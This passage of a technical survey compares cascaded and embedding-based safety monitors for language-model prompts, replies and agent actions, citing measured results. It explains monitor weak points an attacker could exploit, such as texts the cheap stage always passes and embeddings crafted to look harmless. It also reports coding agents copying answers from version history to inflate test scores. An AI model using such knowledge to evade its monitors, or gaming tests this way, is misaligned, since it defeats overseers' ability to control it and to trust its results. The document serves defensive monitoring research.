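| 34% | 388 | 0 | 17.8 ms |
| 61% | 388 | 0 | 23.8 ms |
| Cross-encoder alone | 391 | 1 | 21.8 ms |

When the cascade escalated a third of the texts, it caught 388 violations, compared with 391 for the cross-encoder alone, raised one fewer false alarm, and took about 18% less time. When it escalated 61%, it took longer than the cross-encoder alone and caught no more violations. The first stage was very good on these texts, which resemble its training data, so the test is weak evidence of how the cascade would perform on unfamiliar attacks.

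In Minko and colleagues' cascade, the first stage is the joint version of GLiNER Guard, and the second is YuFeng-XGuard, which has 8 billion parameters. The cascade escalates a text to YuFeng-XGuard when GLiNER Guard's confidence in its verdict is below a threshold. The results are for prompts in PolyGuard, the multilingual test. The times come from single-request speeds on an A100.

| Confidence needed to avoid escalation | Escalated | F1 | Estimated time per prompt |
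|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard alone | 0% | 66.2 | 20 ms |
| 95% | 43% | 77.4 | 42 ms |
| 99% | 62% | 81.1 | 52 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard alone | 100% | 85.8 | 51 ms |

At the stricter setting, the cascade saves no time and scores 4.7 points lower than the large model alone. The cascade might compare better on a busy server, where GLiNER Guard gains a lot from batching.

Escalating 43% of the prompts closed 57% of the gap in F1 between the two models. Escalating the same number at random would have closed very roughly 43%, so GLiNER Guard's confidence is only modestly useful for finding its errors. GLiNER Guard was wrong on enough of the prompts where it was at least 99% confident to account for the remaining quarter of the gap. The pattern is similar for model replies, where escalating 58% raised F1 from 49.1 to 70.2, compared with 79.2 for YuFeng-XGuard.

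These cascades save little time because their two stages take similar amounts of time. An embedding filter in front of a small cross-encoder would also save little, since each stage needs one pass through an encoder. Cascades save much more when the second stage writes out its reasoning, or when the first stage reuses vectors the company already computes for another purpose, such as search.

### Audits of passed texts

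The owner of a two-stage monitor can't tell from its flags which harmful texts the first stage wrongly passed as safe. One remedy is to send a random sample of the passed texts to the second stage anyway. This works well only when the missed texts are common enough to show up in the sample.

In the worked example, the first stage passes about 9.5 million texts, and 50 of them, or one in 190,000, are harmful. A random sample of 10,000 passed texts will probably contain none. By a standard rule of thumb, finding zero cases in a sample of n means the true rate is probably below 3/n, which here is 0.03%. That rate would still allow about 2,850 missed texts, nearly three times the total number of harmful texts in the example.

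The same sample can help detect a large new campaign. Suppose an attacker sends 20,000 texts of a kind that the cheap stage always passes. The sample would contain about 21 of these, and the expensive stage would flag about 19, in addition to its usual 10 or so false alarms. A reviewer would soon notice the pattern. Checking the 10,000 sampled texts adds only about 1.4% to the cascade's cost.

The owner can get more from the same budget by sampling suspicious texts more often, as long as every passed text has some chance of selection. To estimate the total number of misses, the owner counts each harmful text found as 1/p misses, where p is that text's chance of selection. If the audit finds three harmful texts in a group sampled at 1 in 100 and one in a group sampled at 1 in 1,000, the estimate is 300 + 1,000 = 1,300. Checking only texts just below the threshold would leave out the confident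 errors that GuardChain made.

In a planted test, the monitor's owner runs known harmful texts through the first stage and counts how many it escalates. If the stage's true recall is 95%, a test with a thousand texts estimates it to within about 1.4 percentage points. Random audits can't achieve this precision when harm is rare. The result applies only to the kinds of harm that the testers thought to include.

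### Calibration

A monitor is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 90% of the texts with a score of 0.9 are harmful. Escalate-if-unsure depends on calibration because it skips the expensive stage when a score is near 0 or 1. In Chen's tests, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13.1 percentage points for the cheap classifier and 1.1 for the trained cross-encoder.

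Calibration usually fits a mapping from raw scores to observed attack frequencies, using labelled texts that the model didn't train on. It helps with familiar traffic but can't make the monitor recognise an unfamiliar attack. The mapping normally keeps the scores in the same order, so an attack that scored below most harmless texts will still do so after calibration. Majhi and colleagues calibrated one of their word-frequency classifiers this way, and it still caught only 27% of the attacks from new sources.

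Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose that 90% of the texts scoring 0.9 are harmful on a test set in which half of all texts are harmful. In traffic where one text in 10,000 is harmful, a text with that score has about a 0.09% chance of being harmful. A fixed band around 0.5 then has no clear meaning. On a toxicity test where the best cut-off was far from 0.5, GuardChain's standard band sent 99.5% of the texts to the next stage. Choosing the thresholds from measured recall and an acceptable escalation rate is safer than treating 0.5 as the point of greatest doubt.

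Widening the band corrects some of the first stage's confident mistakes but sends more prompts to the expensive stage. When Majhi and colleagues widened it from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side, the cascade's F1 on new sources rose from 0.478 to 0.573, which corresponds to an increase in recall from about 31% to 40%. They also trained a small model to decide which prompts to escalate. On familiar prompts, it improved F1 while escalating only 1.1% of them. On prompts with deliberate misspellings and hidden characters, it escalated 0.4% and did worse than the fixed band, because it had not been trained on such prompts.

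### Escalating texts unlike any in the bank

Distance from known examples gives a cascade information that a harm score leaves out. An embedding filter can escalate a text for either of two reasons:

escalate if the best similarity to a harmful entry is at least τ₁, or the best similarity to any entry is below τ₂

For this to work, the bank needs plenty of ordinary harmless traffic as well as harmful exemplars. Otherwise almost everything would count as unfamiliar.

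In the earlier two-dimensional bank, a text with the embedding (−1, 0) has a similarity of −0.96 or lower to both harmful exemplars, so the threshold filter passes it. The three-neighbour vote also passes it, because two of its three nearest entries are harmless. But its highest similarity to any entry is 0, so with τ₂ set to 0.5, the new rule sends it to the expensive stage. The allow lists in AISIX and WSO2's gateway use a similar test but block unfamiliar texts outright, which would cause many more wrongful refusals in a general chatbot.

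If 2% of the traffic in the worked example is unfamiliar and would otherwise have passed, sending it to the expensive stage raises average compute from 3.5 to 4.5 units per text. That total is 9% of the compute needed to run the expensive stage on every text. If those texts include half of the 50 harmful ones that the cheap stage missed, the cascade catches about 22 more. Majhi and colleagues suggest using the share of unfamiliar words or character strings in a text as a similar signal for word-frequency classifiers, but they didn't test it.

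The owner has to choose τ₂ on recent traffic and keep adding harmless entries, because a new product or a news event can make ordinary texts look unfamiliar and suddenly raise the escalation rate. The rule also can't catch harmful texts that look familiar. A long ordinary document with a short harmful passage may have an embedding close to those of harmless entries, and an attacker can construct a text whose embedding closely matches one of them. Such texts can reach the expensive stage only through a random audit.

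## Do the results hold for model outputs and agent actions?

In the one direct comparison on model replies, embedding similarity and joint scoring again scored nearly the same, but both scored lower than on prompts. For agent actions, no study cited here trains both methods on the same data and tests them at the same false-positive rate. The available tests do show that a monitor needs more information than the action itself, because the same command can be safe or harmful depending on what the user asked for and what the agent has already done.

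### Replies

Whichever method it uses, a monitor that receives only the reply "Yes, you can mix those two" must classify it the same way whether the question was about flour and sugar, which is harmless, or bleach and ammonia, which is dangerous. Putting the question and the reply into one text avoids this problem and needs no extra pass if the text fits within the model's input limit.

When an embedding filter processes a question and its response together, a harmful question followed by a refusal may have an embedding close to that of the same question followed by full instructions, because both texts contain all the question's words. The bank therefore needs refused requests among its harmless entries. A joint model can assess the refusal directly against the policy if it was trained to.

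Minko and colleagues tested GLiNER Guard on replies as well as prompts. The table gives F1 scores. Omni, a third version of GLiNER Guard, reads text and labels jointly but starts from a larger, more general model.

| Monitor | Aegis 2.0, prompts | Aegis 2.0, replies | PolyGuard, prompts | PolyGuard, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard, bi-encoder | 80.2 | 74.4 | 69.5 | 49.9 |
| GLiNER Guard, joint version | 80.2 | 75.7 | 66.2 | 48.5 |
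| GLiNER Guard Omni | 79.8 | 74.6 | 71.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77.2 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 86.4 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 79.2 |

On the multilingual PolyGuard test, the bi-encoder lost 19.6 points and the joint version lost 17.7. (Another table in the same paper lists the joint version's score on replies as 49.1 instead of 48.5.) The two versions score within 1.4 points of each other on both sets of replies, and each leads on one set. Reading the labels together with the text therefore did little to prevent the drop.

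Minko and colleagues attribute the weakness on replies partly to the 384-token limit used in training, since replies can be much longer. That can't be the only cause, because Omni has the same limit and scored 9 to 10 points higher than the compact versions. The replies may also include a smaller share of harmful texts, which would lower F1. But six of the seven large guards in the test lost only 2 to 9 points on PolyGuard, and the seventh gained, so a large part of the compact versions' loss is probably real.

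Replies can be harder or easier to classify than prompts, depending on the dataset. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested a small guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, on two datasets that contain both. Its F1 was higher on prompts than on replies in WildGuard's test set (85.2 vs. 76.4), but lower on prompts than on replies in Aegis 2.0 (76.9 vs. 83.4).

### Long and streamed replies

If a monitor splits a reply of L tokens into windows of w tokens that overlap by o tokens, it needs this many passes, rounded up:

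passes = (L − o) / (w − o)

With an input limit of 384 tokens and an overlap of 64, the bi-encoder version of GLiNER Guard needs 7 passes to read a 2,000-token reply. If every window must also include a 100-token question, only 284 tokens are left for the reply, and it needs 9 passes. The joint version must fit its labels into each window as well. With the same question and 20 labels of 4 tokens each, it needs 14 passes, about 1.6 times as many as the bi-encoder, although the two versions use nearly the same amount of compute on short texts.

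Each extra window also adds a chance of a false alarm. If errors are independent across windows, keeping the false-positive rate for the whole reply at 1% requires a rate per window of about 0.11% with 9 windows, or 0.07% with 14. Neighbouring windows usually cover the same subject and tend to produce the same mistakes, so the real limits are probably less strict.

An encoder with a longer input limit avoids most of the splitting. *98× Faster LLM Routing Without a Dedicated GPU* (2026) describes an encoder extended to 32,000 tokens, which checks requests for jailbreaks and personal data. The longer limit helps a joint model more than an embedding filter, because the filter would still compress the whole text into a single vector, diluting a short harmful passage.

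If users see a reply while the model is writing it, the monitor has to check unfinished text. If it checks the reply n times at equal intervals and rereads from the start each time, it processes (n + 1)/2 times as many tokens as the reply contains, so 20 checks process 10.5 times as many tokens as a single check at the end. Encoders of both kinds have to reread because each new token can change how they represent the earlier ones. A guard model that reads from left to right can store its earlier work and process each token once.

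Qwen3Guard-Stream is a guard of this type that gives a safety label at every position. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses it to find unsafe reasoning and counts a text as unsafe only after two unsafe labels in a row. If each position in a harmless 1,000-position text had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly labelled unsafe, the text would have a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe label but only about a 0.1% chance of two in a row. Real labels at neighbouring positions are strongly correlated, so the rule helps much less than this calculation suggests.

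### One command in four situations

An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, open a page or send a message. Suppose an agent runs a command that deletes a folder called old_drafts. The command is identical in these four cases:

| User's instruction | Earlier step | Is the deletion harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete old_drafts." | none | no |
| "Tell me how big old_drafts is." | none | yes |
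| "Back up old_drafts, then delete it." | the backup succeeded | no |
| "Back up old_drafts, then delete it." | the backup failed | yes |

The command alone has the same embedding in all four cases, so the filter must flag all of them or none. A joint model that reads only the command and a policy has the same limit.

The filter can instead compare the command's embedding with the instruction's. This should catch a deletion when the user asked for a weather forecast. But the first two instructions both name the folder, so both may score as similar to the command. The last two cases have the same instruction and the same command, so their scores are identical.

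A joint model that reads the instruction with the command can check whether the user asked for a deletion, which separates the first two cases. To separate the last two, it also needs the result of the backup. Similarly, it can take into account that the folder belongs to a colleague only if the input includes that fact. An embedding classifier could receive all this context too, but its pooled embedding would have to preserve the difference between "succeeded" and "failed" along with everything else.

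*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested how well Gemini 3.8 Flash, a large language model, judges agent actions with and without the user's request. On AgentHarm, where users ask for harmful things, hiding the request lowered recall from 83% to 76% and left the false-positive rate about the same. Also hiding the agent's stated reason for each action lowered recall by a further 4.4 percentage points, but hiding the reason did not lower recall when the model could see the request. On AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads, hiding the request made no difference because the evidence was in the earlier steps.

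### Limits of reading the context

Even large models that read the action and its context together make many mistakes. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) collected 324 actions by agents that operate a desktop computer. A guard receives the user's instruction, the state of the screen and the proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The best guard was right 79.9% of the time. In 45 full tasks with hazards added to the environment, it reduced unsafe completions from 37.8% to 33.3%, a difference of two tasks, and the share completed safely stayed the same.

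Many false alarms come from actions that look dangerous by themselves. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a guard of the same name that checks individual tool calls. The guard wrongly flagged 307 harmless examples, and the paper classifies 43.6% of them as legitimate uses of sensitive tools. Judging its misses correctly more often required connecting the user's intent, the agent's authority and the effects of several steps. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found a similar problem with agents that act in physical settings. Llama Guard's false-positive rate was 2.68% at the perception stage and 18.39% when it checked planned actions, plausibly because action verbs look riskier out of context.

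The format in which an agent writes an action can also affect a monitor's accuracy. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote tool calls as shell commands that did the same thing. On AgentDojo, the false-positive rates of four of five specialised agent guards rose by 21 to 47 points, while StepGuard's barely changed. The leading general models' error rates changed by at most 3.4 points. Converting the commands back to the original format with a short program removed the effect. Demirkiran and Ernstberger didn't test embedding filters, but embeddings also depend on how the agent writes the command, so a filter's owner should convert actions to one format before embedding them.

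### Guards trained on chats and on agent traces

Some rules apply only to a whole sequence of actions. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, give the example of a shopping agent that may buy one cake and spend at most $200. Each purchase can be acceptable on its own even when the total breaks the rule, so an embedding of a single purchase cannot reveal the violation.

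Wen and colleagues' dataset, PolicyGuardBench, has 59,997 pairs of a written policy and a trajectory, which is the record of an agent's steps. The pairs draw on 733 trajectories from web agents, and 42.4% of the pairs are violations. Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model, PolicyGuard-4B, to read both texts and decide whether the trajectory violates the policy. It reached 90.1% accuracy and took 22.5 milliseconds per pair on an H100 GPU. Without this training, a model of the same family and size scored 69.0%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 90.5% but took 305 milliseconds.

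A language model produced most of the labels, and people who relabelled 287 pairs agreed with 89.8% of the original labels. PolicyGuard-4B's accuracy is therefore already about as high as the labels can measure. The inputs also seem short. The reported computation per pair implies about 320 tokens, but the log of a long agent task can exceed 100,000, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026).

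To stop a violation, a monitor must judge the trajectory before it ends. When Wen and colleagues cut violating trajectories short and relabelled them, PolicyGuard-4B's accuracy was 91.0% after one step and 81.9% after five. They suggest that the first action often reveals where the agent is heading, but a simpler explanation is that few violations have happened by then, so "no violation" is nearly always correct. A 3-billion-parameter model that missed most violations in full trajectories also scored 90.9% after one step. In a live simulation, PolicyGuard-4B raised the share of tasks completed within policy from 10.2% to 16.3%, which matches an increase from 5 to 8 of 49 tasks.

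Guards trained on chats did badly on this dataset. Llama Guard 3 scored 42.5% accuracy and 59.5 F1, almost exactly what a monitor would get by flagging everything. Pham and colleagues tested several guards on PolicyGuardBench, on ATBench, which contains records of agents using tools, and on DynaBench, which tests policies written by users. The table gives F1 scores.

| Guard | Trained mainly on | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
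|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | chats | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | chats | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| AgentDoG-4B | agent traces | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | policies and trajectories | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | chats and agent traces | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

To build UniGuard-0.6B, Pham and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 1,000 safety cases as a conversation, a record of one agent's actions and a record of several agents working together. They then trained Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B to classify every version correctly and to give versions of the same case similar internal vectors. The training barely changed the model's average score on ordinary prompts and replies, but it greatly improved the score on ATBench. The score on PolicyGuardBench rose from 4.3 to 64.8, which is only 5.3 points above what flagging everything would score.

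Pham and colleagues also took one version of a case and searched for its nearest neighbour, the text with the most similar vector. This was another version of the same case only 3% of the time before training and 43% after. A bank of harmful chat prompts may therefore miss the same harm when it appears in an agent's log. The vectors came from a guard model rather than an encoder built for search, so an ordinary embedding model might do better. A filter also needs only a neighbour with the right label, which is easier to find than the same case.

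A different system with a similar name, *PolicyGuard*, checks the prompts developers send to coding agents. Park, Kim and Shim (2026) designed it to stop passwords, personal data and confidential information from reaching the agent. A language model reads each prompt together with a 106-line policy. On 927 test prompts, it stopped 96.5% of those it should have stopped and 3.0% of the harmless ones, with a median delay of 669 milliseconds. With the same policy, three other models stopped between 64% and 90% of the prompts they should have stopped. These results add to the evidence on prompt screening but don't measure how well joint reading works on agents' actions.

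### Comparing a plan with the user's task

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two methods on agents. For its test, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into copies of valid agent plans. For example, one altered plan for a telephone customer includes a search for new apps to download.

| Method | F1 | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the step embeddings, best outlier detector | 0.69 | not reported |
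| Embedding similarity between task and plan, after training | about 0.82 | not reported |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Four language models as judges | 0.81 to 0.95 | 557 to 892 ms |

Averaging the step embeddings works poorly because valid steps dilute the wrong ones. For the second method, Advani trained a small encoder to give a task and its correct plan similar vectors. Trajectory Guard also compares a task vector with a plan vector, but it uses a small recurrent network that processes the step embeddings in order and so can learn which sequences are normal. Trajectory Guard's F1 falls from 0.96 on plans of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 on plans of 11 or more. Advani attributes the drop to compressing each plan into one fixed-length vector.

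These results show that a trained comparison of embeddings can find steps that don't belong to the task, but not that it matches joint scoring on harmful actions. The embedding methods were trained on this data and the judges were not, and three of the judges ran over the internet, which adds delay. The most important limitation is that many of the inserted steps are off-topic, which makes them easier for similarity to catch than an unrequested deletion of the folder the user was asking about. Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections of real failures, where it caught 86% and 92%, but neither collection included normal plans, so there is no false-positive rate for these tests.

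### Searching agent logs

The log search that finds past uses of a new attack can also find cases where an agent repeated a known incident. A search for the folder deletion would also return permitted deletions, so a person or a joint model has to read each match with its instruction and earlier steps.

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, found that the raw text of coding agents' actions can cluster by software project instead of by purpose, so they had a language model summarise each action in general terms and embedded the summaries. This adds a language-model call per action, which costs far more than the embedding, though smaller models did nearly as well as larger ones.

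Hodoscope can also find problems that nobody has described yet. It compares groups of agents and highlights types of action that are unusually common in one group for a person to inspect. Across more than 63,000 actions, it helped reveal that agents on the Commit0 coding test were copying answers from the project's version history. After the organisers closed the loophole, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In three such investigations, reviewers following Hodoscope's order reached a confirmed case after an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. The method works only if the misbehaviour is more common in one group than in another.

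A joint judge also had trouble with this kind of action. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading the version history in another coding test, and the model called this "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the loophole.

Similarity can also retrieve the wrong incidents. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), an agent that repairs software looked up past failures by embedding similarity. Failures with similar symptoms sometimes ranked above those with the same cause, and the agent solved fewer problems than it did without memory. The risk is greater in a monitor because, as *LiSA* (2026) points out, a single badly chosen past case can lead a guard to allow something unsafe.

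One way to limit that risk is to let past cases make the monitor stricter but never more lenient. The guard in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) looks up similar past cases and, if they were high-risk, switches to a more cautious mode that uses more reasoning. A misleading match then leads to extra computation or a false alarm, but it can't get a harmful action approved.
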